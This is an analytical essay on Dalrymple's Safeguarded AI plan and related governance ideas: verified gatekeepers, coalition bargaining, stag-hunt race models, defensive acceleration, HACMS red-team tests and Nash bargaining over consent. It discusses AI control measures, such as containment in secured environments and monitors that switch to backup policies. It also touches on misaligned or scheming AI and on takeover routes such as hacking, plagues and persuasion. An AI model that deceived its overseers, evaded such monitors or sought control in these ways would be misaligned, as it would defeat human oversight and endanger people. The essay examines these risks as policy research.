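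Verification helps most with the risk of accidents. Critch feared that an AGI sent to destroy other people's hardware might be deceptive or misaligned in ways its owners did not understand. In Dalrymple's design, the powerful system stays inside a secured computing environment, and only plans that pass the checker leave it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) adds a monitor that compares events with the world model and switches to the backup policy when they diverge. The monitor suits an electricity grid, where the backup policy can keep power flowing. It would help much less after a system had disabled a foreign data centre by mistake, because no backup policy can undo that.

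Force also makes the proof harder, because the result depends on how people respond. Dalrymple wanted the world model to leave human decisions largely open, so that the best way to avoid disturbing people's lives would be not to interfere with them. The guarantee must hold under the least favourable model. If a nuclear-armed government in one of the models responds to an attack on its data centres with missiles, a policy of attacking them cannot pass. The designers could get it through only by narrowing the range of reactions that the models allow, which would mean trusting their own judgement of what another government will tolerate. Applied strictly, the method would probably exclude the acts that rivals fear most. It might exclude everything else too, if the specification also counts catastrophes caused by other people's AI and one of the models includes such a catastrophe whatever the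 system does.

Even if the system were verified, outsiders would still fear what its sponsors want. If the specification allows the system to disable a foreign laboratory, proof that it works as specified gives the laboratory more reason to worry. The members of a coalition might stop racing one another, but a bloc of governments is also better able than a company to carry out a threat. Its negotiations would take years, and outsiders would hear of them and could use the time to join, build their own system faster, or sabotage the project before it was ready.

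The terms on offer would affect which of these they chose. Dalrymple lists an ethical obligation to propose processes that come as close as possible to benefiting every citizen fairly. He also gave the practical reason that engineers and governments need to be able to work together "without hiding their goals". That is a reasonable answer to Critch's worry about distrust inside the laboratory, since staff with nothing to hide have less cause to suspect one another. But coercion may begin long before there is a verified system. To stop someone else from deploying an unsafe superintelligence first, Dalrymple called for "effectively-global" limits on computing power, with monitoring on the same scale. Governments would have to enforce those limits against countries that rejected them, and no proof about an AI system covers what governments do.

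Critch's employee with the thumb drive remains a problem, though he would need to steal more than the finished policy. A defender of the plan, replying under Dalrymple's list, conceded that someone could replace the deliberately vague model of human behaviour with a detailed model of how nervous systems respond to language. The checker would still work correctly, but the policy it passed would probably manipulate people. Outsiders therefore have to consider who might control the system later, as well as who controls it now.

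A vote should make rash action less likely, partly because the most confident group could no longer act alone on a mistaken estimate. But if an outsider seemed close to building AGI, members could argue for voting before the reviewers had checked the models. Critch's emergency rule would reduce rivals' fear of attack more than a vote would. A coalition could promise to use force only against AI that was already out of control or a project that was plainly unsafe, and publish its criteria. A foreign laboratory would then know how to avoid an attack, though it would still have to trust the coalition to judge what counts as an emergency. Dalrymple has not said whether his coalition would wait for an emergency or shut down every rival project in advance, so a government deciding whether to race against it would have to plan for its projects being shut down in advance.

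## The case that a bargained and verified deployment is a collective act

Dalrymple hoped that a government in that position would join the coalition instead of racing against it, and he gave his reasons in his governance annex to Kolly and Segerie's 2023 explanation. If everyone who could build dangerous AI helped decide what the verified system would do, there would be nobody left to overrule. Deploying it would still be a pivotal act in Arbital's sense, but they would all have carried it out together. This works only if they join willingly, and most of the argument on Dalrymple's side is about why they would.

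### Reasons to join

His first reason was decision-makers' self-interest. He thought they would be more willing to develop safer AI together if they could see beforehand how the coalition would govern the result, and if that arrangement was better for each of them than the existing race. He said this can persuade only people who believe they might win the race and still face a real chance of existential catastrophe. He was more optimistic than some that many of the relevant people already believed that.

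Bargaining would make the arrangement better for each member. Every stakeholder would state its own goals and could supply its own world model if it disagreed with the others about the facts. For example, a government might think the other members underestimate how much a policy would harm its harvests. If the coalition admitted that government's model to the set, the proof would have to hold under it too, even if every other member thought the model was wrong. This would protect a minority more than an ordinary vote does.

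Members could also try the method on smaller decisions first. Dalrymple suggested that early versions might help stakeholders divide money and computing power among research projects, by giving them a simple shared model and using the same kind of bargaining. A government that had benefited from a few such bargains would have some reason to join a larger one.

Dalrymple also wanted to give people an outcome to work towards as well as a disaster to avoid, and Kolly and Segerie thought that governments would find this more attractive than a slowdown. Similarly, he chose 2029 as the target for an international consortium so that people who want AI to advance quickly would not feel the plan was holding them back.

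The annex does include compulsion, though. Dalrymple wrote that the "imposition" of his kind of model, through regulation or limits on computing power, could be justified by fairness and public benefit as well as safety. Companies might therefore have no choice about taking part, even in his most hopeful account. That is ordinary regulation when a company's own elected government makes the rule, but a foreign company, or a country that had no part in making the rule, could reasonably object.

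He acknowledged that somebody would also have to decide which stakeholders get the most bargaining power, and mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as possibilities. Kolly and Segerie asked whether religions, companies and future generations would count as stakeholders. Until somebody answers these questions, it is hard to assess the promise that the arrangement is better for each party, because nobody knows who the parties are.

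The case also rests on how the coalition would divide the work. Dalrymple expected different parts of the architecture to suit the strengths of different AI laboratories, so that many companies and countries could contribute, as in the Apollo programme or the International Space Station. He contrasted this with plans that depend on tuning a single artefact, which would more naturally produce another Manhattan Project. If each partner supplied something that the others could not easily replace, no partner could deploy the system alone. But although thousands of companies worked on Apollo, one government decided what the rockets were for, whereas several governments share control of the space station. So dividing the work makes a deployment collective only if the partners also share authority over it.

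The 2024 programme became somewhat more like the Manhattan Project. Dalrymple planned to have one British organisation do all the machine-learning work in secret, because the results could help people misuse AI and couldn't be taken back once they spread. The modelling tools and the proof checker would be public. The secrecy was sensible, but it meant that outsiders could have checked the system's proofs but not helped build its most powerful part.

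Dalrymple's plan should also attract members because it deals with misuse as well as accidents. Kolly and Segerie counted it among the few plans that do both, and expected this to win over more stakeholders. A government that fears a rival's obedient AI would not be reassured by a proof that the AI will do what its owner wants. Under the plan, the stakeholders choose the goals together, so no single owner gets to use the system against the others.

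Segerie's review praised the plan as a somewhat democratic pivotal act, but only in comparison with other pivotal acts. He admired Dalrymple's coalition-building, including a joint manifesto with well-known scientists, but thought the plan would probably not happen in time. International coordination had turned out to be an even bigger bottleneck than he expected. Governments were not seriously considering a "CERN for AI", a jointly run laboratory like the European one for particle physics, and he noted that every rival plan had the same problem.

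### The race as a stag hunt

Dalrymple argued more exactly that participation could be voluntary, using a game in which two players each choose a safe design or mainstream AI. The numbers are in the appendix to the first version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024). An accident is worth 0 to both players. Winning the race with a mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned is worth 1, and losing to one is worth 0.1. Mainstream AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing an accident, and a safe design has a 0.6 per cent chance. A player who chooses the safe design while the other chooses mainstream AI has a 5 per cent chance of finishing first.

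In Dalrymple's favourable case, the safe route takes ten years, during which safe systems earn 16.9 per cent of what unconstrained AI would. He discounted later income at 5.33 per cent a year, the US Federal Reserve's interest rate when he wrote, so the delay reduces the value of winning from 1 to about 0.66.

| | The rival chooses the safe design | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You choose the safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
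| You race | 0.51 | 0.28 |

When both players race, for example, each has an even chance of winning and half of all races end in an accident, so each player's expected payoff is 0.5 × (1 + 0.1) / 2, or about 0.28. A player who races against a safe rival nearly always wins but still has an accident half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.51.

If your rival chooses the safe design, you do better by choosing it too (0.66 against 0.51). If your rival races, you do better by racing too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together and either can catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict involving advanced AI, the stag is worth 3 to each hunter and a rabbit is worth 1 if both hunt rabbits. A stag hunt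 has two Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. In one, both hunters go for the stag, and in the other, both go for rabbits.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, so they need somebody to enforce an agreement. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each side will keep an agreement as long as it expects the other to do so. If the race to build AI is a stag hunt, governments could stay in Dalrymple's coalition without being forced, because leaving would make them worse off.

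Whether the game is a stag hunt depends on how long the safe route takes and how much it earns along the way. Dalrymple thought that people in 2024 expected it to take 30 years and earn 3 per cent of what unconstrained AI would. On those figures, both players would be better off racing than cooperating, which he called "deadlock". He hoped that successful demonstrations would change the expectation to 13 years and 6 per cent. That would make the game a stag hunt, which by his rounded figures requires less than 15 years and more than 5 per cent.

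The time limit matters more than the income. At exactly 5 per cent, Dalrymple's formula allows a wait of about 14 years, slightly less than his rounded condition, and it would allow about 13 even if the safe systems earned nothing. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, he said that with a successful programme everyone could rationally hold off on full superintelligence for about 12 years, assuming a discount rate of around 5 per cent. He thought the wait could be much longer if people came to value the distant future more, as some already do about climate change. With a rate of 1 per cent, which he also tried in the thesis, the formula allows roughly 70 years. Whether a government would join willingly therefore depends heavily on its patience.

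### How sure each player must be

Even if an agreement is an equilibrium, it may never begin, because each player has to expect the other to cooperate. On the payoffs above, a government does better with the safe design only if it thinks its rival is at least 57 per cent likely to choose it too. If it has no idea what its rival will do and treats the two choices as equally likely, it expects 0.37 from the safe design and about 0.40 from racing, so it races. If the safe route takes 13 years and earns 6 per cent, the threshold rises to about 87 per cent.

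In the interview, Dalrymple called the difficulty of knowing whether others are following the same path the "assurance dilemma", and he expected formal verification to help with it. Even if an AI system would have given the right answer without verification, other people could not tell whether it was scheming unless they could check. The thesis included a related plan for a public platform on which several actors could check proof certificates from one another's AI systems, to confirm that the systems complied with internationally agreed rules. The platform would help with the systems a government chose to submit, but it would not reveal a second, secret project.

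Each player also has to be frightened enough of its own mainstream AI. Dalrymple's 50 per cent accident risk is an assumption, which he defended in a footnote as the least confident estimate when there are only two possible outcomes. In his ten-year case, a player who puts the risk below about 34 per cent does better by racing, even against a rival who is certain to choose the safe design. For that player the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. With a 1 per cent discount rate, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent. A government that put the risk at 10 per cent would have a reason to cooperate if it was very patient, but would need somebody to restrain it if it discounted the future as investors do.

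### What a third party does to the argument

The game has two players, but more than two governments and companies might build dangerous AI. Suppose a government faces five rivals, any one of which could spoil the agreement by racing, and judges their choices to be independent. To be 57 per cent sure that none will race, it must be 89 per cent sure of each one. With ten rivals, it must be about 95 per cent sure of each. Dalrymple could reply that a few leaders matter far more than the rest, which is true when the question is who can win a race.

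Dalrymple, however, counted the risk of an accident only from whichever AI finishes first. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, considers what happens if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause a catastrophe. In its two-player model, pausing then becomes the only equilibrium above a certain level of risk, which supports Dalrymple's case for cooperation between the two. But the same possibility weakens his case once there is a third party, because a small project that could never win the race might still kill everyone, even under an agreement that satisfied every leading laboratory.

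A single defector would therefore bring back the need for enforcement, and the others would have a strong reason to want it. A player who chooses the safe design expects 0.66 if the rival cooperates and 0.08 if the rival races. Coalition members who found someone racing could abandon the agreement and race too, accept the 0.08, or stop the racer. Stopping the racer would look by far the best unless it had very serious drawbacks. A coalition that every member had joined freely would then have the same reason to use force as Yudkowsky's lone laboratory. The members' agreement would make the use of force their collective act, but the defector would not have agreed to anything.

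In Dalrymple's game nobody can sabotage a rival, because the only choices are the safe design and mainstream AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, models a race between the United States and China in which sabotage is possible. Cooperation produced the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium was mutual sabotage. Root started from a prisoner's dilemma played once, so his result depends on assumptions, as Dalrymple's does. Another essay on LessWrong, *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, adds that a government cannot easily tell when a rival's AI is about to become decisive, and so may strike early. The essay recommends a shared AI programme that every partner can verify, so that no rational actor would want to develop AI in secret. This is close to Dalrymple's hope, and it also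 relies on every dangerous actor being rational and being admitted to the programme.

Dalrymple's argument is strongest if it claims only that force might be needed less often. Nobody would have to stop a government that prefers the coalition to the race. A laboratory that planned from the start to disable all its competitors could not claim to reduce the need for force in this way. But the coalition would have to say what it intends to do about the last few governments that refuse, and the game cannot determine what that should be.

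### A consensus that looks less likely

Dalrymple's programme no longer relies on this argument. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, he said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary AI development would supply many of the abilities he had wanted to build, so he stopped the machine-learning part of the programme before choosing a team. He also wanted results sooner. On the podcast, he had estimated that AI would be too dangerous to release but still containable for six or seven years on the default path of development. Waiting 12 years would require everybody to leave that path, and faster progress left less time to persuade them.

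Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, set out its new aims in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis v2.0*. She wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely", and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient instead. Her version omits the cooperative equilibrium, which had been central to the 2024 account of how the programme would change the world. She kept the concern for legitimacy and widened it in one respect: Dalrymple's test in *AI Neorealism* counted decision-makers with strategic weight, whereas Ammann wanted specifications to come close to what "affected publics" would endorse after reflection.

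Her judgement about consensus fits what governments were doing. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, still acknowledged the risks of AI in 2024, but its 2025 statement on AI and prosperity dealt almost entirely with the benefits. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described the same change at the AI summit in France and the Munich Security Conference. Dalrymple's game is a prisoner's dilemma for governments that see little danger in racing.

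None of this refutes the claim that a deployment would be a collective act if everyone concerned agreed to it, but such agreement is less likely now than it was in 2023. Anyone who set out to stabilize the world with verified AI today would probably have to start with some of the parties and decide what to do about the others, which is the situation the voluntary argument was meant to avoid. Ammann's programme avoids it differently, by working on things such as secure software that one country can adopt without any other country's agreement.

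## The case for defence without stopping anyone

A water company does not need permission from potential attackers to install a better firewall. Ammann's programme relies on this principle, as does a wider school of thought that holds verified AI should make likely targets harder to harm and leave other people's AI projects alone. If enough such defences could end the acute risk period, no laboratory would have to close, so the question of its consent to closing would not arise.

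### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, gave this view its best-known name, d/acc. He wants people to speed up defensive technology more than offensive technology, without giving more power to a central authority. The "d" stands for several words, including decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive. Buterin set out the idea in his essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He returned to it a year later in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025).

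Buterin thinks that free societies depend on defence being easy. Where attack is easy, he expects either a catastrophe or a protector who takes charge and never gives up power. A laboratory that disabled all its rivals to save the world would be such a protector. He adds that central authorities can cause the harm they are supposed to prevent. In the case of Covid-19, he suspects that research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, and he notes that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus travels through the air.

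He imagines how people might defeat a new virus in 2042. Owners of pocket air testers download an update that detects it from a single breath. Air filters already slow its spread, and about 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive. Each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak ends in two months. The story and its figures are invented, but they show why defence is attractive. The filters would work just as well whether the virus came from an animal, a terrorist or an AI, so nobody would have to find the culprit first.

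Buterin applies the same reasoning to an AI that tries to take over the world. It might hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another, and he wants a defence against each. Verified software is most obviously useful against hacking.

### ARIA's change of aim

The first version of Safeguarded AI was meant to restrict other people's AI, but by agreement. According to Ammann, it aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verifiable gatekeeper. Governments would presumably have had to enforce that rule against developers who disagreed.

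The change began when Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning work. He told ARIA that he would probably have rejected every competing team anyway. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work into open-source tools for modelling and proof.

On its programme page, ARIA gives a reason that matters more for legitimacy. Rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI, meaning AI that is useful for both good and harm, might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI it controls. If anyone can download a dangerous model, somebody must either put a gatekeeper on every computer in the world or, as ARIA's new programme does, protect the targets.

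Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems, radar and air traffic control once sent signals along dedicated wires. Many of these connections now use the internet, where more and more people can use AI to attack them. Ammann's May 2026 thesis made cybersecurity the programme's first application. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, though the first round will run to completion.

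In September 2026 ARIA invited teams to build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each finished system. Bids close on 31 October, and ARIA has not yet announced the winners of an earlier call, so its case for defence still rests mostly on an American programme that ended in 2017.

### The HACMS experiments

That programme was High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to build vehicles that remote hackers could not take over. Kathleen Fisher, who led it, is now ARIA's chief executive. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the work.

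The researchers first gave a red team of professional attackers six weeks with ordinary vehicles and their source code. The attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the whole system never misuses memory, which removes a large class of attacks. They also proved that it discards any message without the right credentials or format and eventually acts on every proper message it receives. The red team had another six weeks, again with all the code and design documents, and could not break in wirelessly.

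The next test was more relevant to old infrastructure, whose owners can seldom replace all their software at once. The researchers ran an unverified camera program on the quadcopter alongside the verified flight software, and used a small verified operating-system core called seL4 to keep the two apart. Boeing did something similar with its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots. This time the red team also had full administrator control of the unverified software from the start. After six weeks it had not broken out of that software or disrupted either vehicle. In one test it attacked from on board during a flight and destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

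In the last phase the researchers added a verified monitor that overrides any command to leave a permitted area. Neither a malicious mechanic who loaded malware nor a camera with malware already installed could make the helicopter leave that area. DARPA says that parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries have adopted the tools. According to *SMACCM*, the project page of Trustworthy Systems, the group that helped build the quadcopter's software, DARPA chose HACMS in 2023 as its most impactful programme, judged ten years on.

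The results are impressive, but the test was narrow. The red team could not touch the vehicles or attack their hardware, which the researchers assumed to be correct. Jamming could still block messages. Fisher and colleagues addressed only programming errors, not weak passwords or careless users. The red team was also human and had six weeks. An AI could try far more attacks, but extra attempts would not help if the proved property holds. It would have to look for a false assumption behind the proof.

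### The cost of proof

Verified software is rare mainly because verification takes so much work. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has 480,000. Designing and writing the code took two person-years, and proving it correct took eleven more. At that rate, a program of a million lines would need about 1,100 person-years of proof. Fisher and colleagues recommend verifying the parts that can keep failures elsewhere from spreading, as seL4 did when the camera program was attacked, rather than verifying everything.

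Ammann hopes that AI will do most of the remaining work. The evidence she cites is encouraging but indirect. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks, but this tested whether it could write software, not whether it could prove the software correct. She also lists research on AI that proves mathematical olympiad problems in a formal language, but those proofs are far shorter than the one for seL4.

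Better AI helps attackers too, and Ammann treats their growing ability as a reason to hurry. She does not estimate which side is gaining faster. An attacker can begin at once and needs only one hole in software already running. Defenders have to write a replacement, prove it correct and persuade thousands of owners to install it. They gain an advantage only after that, and they gain it because a better attacker cannot undo a sound proof.

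Liability law could speed up installation. Fisher and colleagues suggest that verification might become a good investment if software companies had to pay for the damage caused by faults in their products. Buterin would also consider making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it during a catastrophe. Both rules would be compulsory, but each government would apply them to companies under its own laws, and no foreign laboratory would have to stop its work.

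### Safety as respect for boundaries

A firewall needs only a fairly simple specification, but a system that protects people in general needs a much broader one. Dalrymple hoped to write it in terms of boundaries. Critch, whose work he drew on, defines a boundary as the approximate causal separation of regions in a physical or abstract space. Critch's examples, reproduced in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a digital firewall and a national border.

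The mathematics uses Markov blankets. Let I be the state of whatever is inside, O the state of the outside, and B the state of the boundary. The boundary is a perfect blanket if

P(I, O | B) = P(I | B) × P(O | B).

If you already know the state of the boundary, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. Skin is only approximately a boundary of this kind. Roughly, an outside influence, such as a stabbing, violates the boundary when it affects the inside without passing through the boundary in the normal way.

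Such a specification would cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, because removing a tumour would mean crossing the boundary the system was supposed to protect. Kolly and Segerie thought it could be risky to rely on such a partial list for decades while the system was changing the world.

Surgery is a harder case. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple said that a simple boundary-protector might stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour even though the patient had consented. Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" would let people open their own boundaries, but Dalrymple did not yet see how to fill in the mathematical details. Dalrymple could therefore specify that nobody may enter, but not yet when somebody has permission. The specification would need to include this to distinguish a welcome defence system from an unwelcome one.

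### Harm the system causes and harm it allows

Dalrymple has described the aim in two ways that sound alike but require different things. In January 2023 he wrote that his favourite goal for an AI was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". That August he wrote that plans should avoid violating "the natural boundaries of humans". A system can avoid violating boundaries by doing nothing, but to defend them it has to act against threats from other people.

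The difference is clear when a checker decides which policies pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe next year. Under an own-harm rule, the system must not raise the chance of catastrophe or break into anybody's property. Under an all-harm rule, the chance of catastrophe must be at most 2 per cent, whoever causes it.

| What the system does | Chance of catastrophe | Own-harm rule | All-harm rule |
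|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | Passes | Fails |
| Hardens some targets | 3% | Passes | Fails |
| Hardens nearly all targets | 1% | Passes | Passes |
| Disables the laboratory | 1% | Fails | Passes |

The own-harm rule requires the system to leave the laboratory alone and allows it to do nothing at all, while the all-harm rule requires it to act. Under the all-harm rule, the system can still leave the laboratory alone if it can harden nearly all targets. If its best hardening leaves the risk at 3 per cent, it must disable the laboratory to pass. The designers could forbid break-ins under the all-harm rule too, but in that case no policy would pass and the coalition would have nothing to deploy.

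The own-harm rule protects the laboratory only because a break-in counts as harm. If only catastrophes counted, the rule would allow disabling the laboratory, since that lowers the risk. Ammann's thesis gives an example of a specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". A limit like this never requires a system to attack anyone, but whether it forbids an attack depends on which outcomes count as harmful.

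People discussing the boundaries compilation faced the same choice. One commenter argued that most people would have approved of killing Hitler in 1940, although it would have violated his boundaries. The compiler wondered whether the theory needed a rule to "minimize net boundary violations", which is close to the all-harm rule, but disliked how near that came to utilitarianism. The commenter also pointed out a weakness of the own-harm rule. An AI could run the whole economy until people had forgotten how to, then stop, and everybody would starve even though the AI had invaded nobody. The compiler replied that stopping would be a kind of theft if the AI had promised to support people.

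Under davidad's 2022 draft, the system would start with the own-harm rule and apparently switch to the all-harm rule after the initial building period, presumably because a new system could not prevent every catastrophe at once. The switch matters for consent because a country might tolerate equipment whose only duty is to do no harm. On a date chosen by the coalition, the same equipment would acquire a duty to prevent catastrophes and might have to act against that country's laboratories.

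### From firewalls to data centres

A verified firewall is clearly defensive. It runs on its owner's equipment and only stops a hostile laboratory from breaking in. But the same tools can protect weapons. HACMS demonstrated them on a military helicopter and also studied their use in networked weapon systems. An army that nobody can hack has less to fear from starting a war, so a foreign government could reasonably worry about verified software in missiles while welcoming it in ARIA's examples, such as water systems and power grids.

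Pathogen monitoring is defensive as long as a city tests its own waste water and air. Buterin also suggests cryptography that would let people share readings from their air testers without revealing anything else about themselves. A virus that begins abroad is harder to catch early without foreign data. A government can buy that data or trade its own for it, and the other country remains free to refuse. If the government instead threatened penalties to force an inspection of a foreign laboratory, it would be coercing the other country, even if it wanted only information.

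Limits on chips are a form of prevention, because they stop people from building or running AI. Buterin nevertheless proposed such a limit for emergencies. His "soft pause" would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. New industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military links, all signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover every chip, so the bodies could not shut down one country alone. Laptops would be exempt, and he hoped that aiming for less than 100 per cent would avoid forcing harsh measures on small countries.

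Buterin contrasted this with a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept a limit on its computers. Buterin thought it better to limit everyone equally and do the hard work of cooperating. An equal limit removes the complaint that one side is disarming the other, but it doesn't mean that everyone has agreed to it. Since the chips need all three signatures, any one of the signing bodies could halt industrial AI everywhere, including in countries that have no influence over that body. Buyers would know the conditions in advance, but so few companies make advanced chips that a country might have no other supplier.

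Disabling a foreign data centre is prevention by force. A cyberattack would get past a firewall and cross a national border, both of which are on Critch's list of boundaries, and a raid would also break through the fence. Verified AI might choose the target more carefully or limit the damage, but the owner would still not have consented.

### Whether defence would be enough

Buterin does not claim that defence alone would be enough in time. People in AI safety made the criticism he found most compelling. They warned that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. The world could not build all his defences in six years, they argued, so someone would also have to slow down the dangerous projects. He proposed liability and the soft pause in response, but admitted that both were stopgaps because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five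 years. He wants to use the extra time to build defences. The best-known advocate of defence would therefore accept temporary coercion if AI advanced too quickly.

Verified software also protects against only some of the dangers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hostile AI tries hacking, a plague and persuasion, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If verified software made hacking impossible, the chance would still be 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. The true benefit might be larger, since an AI that cannot hack into laboratories and social networks would find the other two harder. But it is difficult even to say what a proof of protection against persuasion would have to prove. Dalrymple's list of catastrophes also includes an AI that buys up the means of production through individually innocent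 trades, and a firewall would allow each trade because its owner wanted to make it.

Yudkowsky would add that a superintelligence would find some route that nobody had thought to defend. If he is right, hardening can only delay the catastrophe. His objection is much weaker when the threat is less capable AI in the hands of criminals or careless companies. A verified firewall could plausibly stop that kind of threat, and it may arrive first.

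Defence can weaken the case for force even if it cannot end the acute risk period. A coalition that attacks a data centre ought to show that nothing milder would have worked, and it cannot do that if it has left its own power grid open to attack. Better defences also reduce the danger that any single laboratory poses, so the coalition would need stronger evidence to justify stopping one.

Dalrymple has become much less pessimistic. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he argued that AI systems now understand human values well enough that we are probably "in the right basin", although he did not think the systems of 2026 would be flawless overseers of a pivotal process. The title of a podcast episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, gives his estimate of the chance of doom as 5 per cent. That is still an enormous risk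 and a good reason to fund defences that need nobody else's permission, but it is a much weaker reason to attack a country that disagrees with the estimate.

Ammann's programme avoids being accused of planning a pivotal act partly because it aims lower than the 2022 draft did. In her thesis, she promises better software and more resilient infrastructure, not an end to the acute risk period. A government could adopt everything the programme produces and still conclude that some foreign project was too dangerous to leave alone. It would then have to seek the kind of international agreement that she considers less likely than before, or act without one.

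## Whether a bargaining procedure amounts to consent

Governments would find an international agreement easier to defend if everyone it affects had really consented to it. Dalrymple's plan gives much of the negotiating to a computer program, the bargaining solver, which chooses a policy based on what each stakeholder wants. The choice can be fair by an exact mathematical standard, but the program takes as given who is bargaining and what each of them would get without a deal. Most of the argument about consent concerns those two inputs.

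### How the solver chooses a policy

Turan and colleagues described a small version for decisions such as dividing a public budget. The software asks each participant which features of the decision matter to her and proposes a way to measure each one. If she mentions fairness, it might suggest the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If she wants a particular project to go ahead, it sets a threshold for that project. She then gives each feature a weight, and the weighted sum is her utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome.

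The procedure also needs predictions of each decision's likely outcomes. In the simplest version, a council of experts would write these down. In the full architecture, the world model makes the predictions, and the solver uses them to calculate each stakeholder's expected utility under each policy.

The solver then keeps only the Pareto-optimal policies, those where no stakeholder could gain without another losing. This does little to ensure fairness, since a policy that gives everything to one party can be Pareto-optimal. Several policies usually remain, so the solver needs a rule for choosing among them.

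Turan and colleagues suggested the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, meaning what each party receives if bargaining fails. Let uᵢ(p) be the utility of stakeholder i under policy p, and dᵢ its utility at the disagreement point. The solution is the policy p that maximizes

(u₁(p) − d₁) × (u₂(p) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(p) − dₙ),

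provided that uᵢ(p) ≥ dᵢ for every stakeholder.

Multiplying the gains favours balanced outcomes. If two parties gain 3 each, the product is 9, but if one gains 5 and the other gains 1, it is 5. The units don't matter, because a government that doubles all the numbers it reports doubles its gain under every policy, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The solver therefore never has to decide whether one country's gain is worth more than another's.

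The bargaining procedure may also result in a lottery over decisions. Turan and colleagues would first list the Pareto-optimal decisions and then assign them the probabilities that maximize the product. davidad wanted the random numbers to come from a public source that anyone can verify, so that no party could rig the draw.

### Three governments and two policies

Suppose governments A and B have advanced AI laboratories and government C has none. The three governments can leave things as they are or choose one of two policies.

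| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Policy 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Policy 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

If only A and B bargain, policy 1 scores (9 − 2) × (7 − 2) = 35 and policy 2 scores (5 − 2) × (6 − 2) = 12. The solver chooses policy 1, and C falls from 3 to 2 without having taken part. The 2022 draft would allow this because it requires a strong Pareto improvement (a change that makes every party better off) only for an "implementation-adequate coalition". A and B are such a coalition if they can build and run the system without C.

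If C joins the bargaining, the solver has to reject policy 1, because it would leave C below its status quo of 3. Policy 2 wins with a score of 3 × 4 × 2 = 24. Everyone is better off than before because C was included in the bargaining.

Now suppose that A and B can first make C's fallback worse. They might threaten to cut off its chips and disable its data centres, so that C would get 0 without a deal. Policy 1 then scores 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 and policy 2 scores 3 × 4 × 5 = 60. Policy 1 wins again, and this time C agrees to it, because 2 is better than 0. C gets the same outcome as when it was left out of the bargaining, but A and B can now point to its agreement. Nash included such threats in a 1953 paper, in which each player chooses a threat before the bargaining begins and the threats set the disagreement point.

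Lotteries make the result less extreme. Without the threat, the solver would give policy 1 a probability of only about 2 per cent, and C's expected utility would be 4.9. With the threat, the probability rises to about 61 per cent and C's expected utility falls to 3.2, slightly more than its original status quo. The threat still reduces C's expected utility by more than a third.

Dalrymple's early code for two parties used a different disagreement point, called Random Dictator. If bargaining fails, a lottery picks one party, which then chooses the policy alone. This makes threats useless, since what C could get outside the talks no longer enters the calculation. But it also removes the guarantee that C will do at least as well as it does now. Of the three governments, A and B would each pick policy 1 and C would pick policy 2. The only result that gives no government less than the fallback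 is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of policy 1. C's average payoff is then 3, which is no improvement, and its actual payoff will probably be 2.

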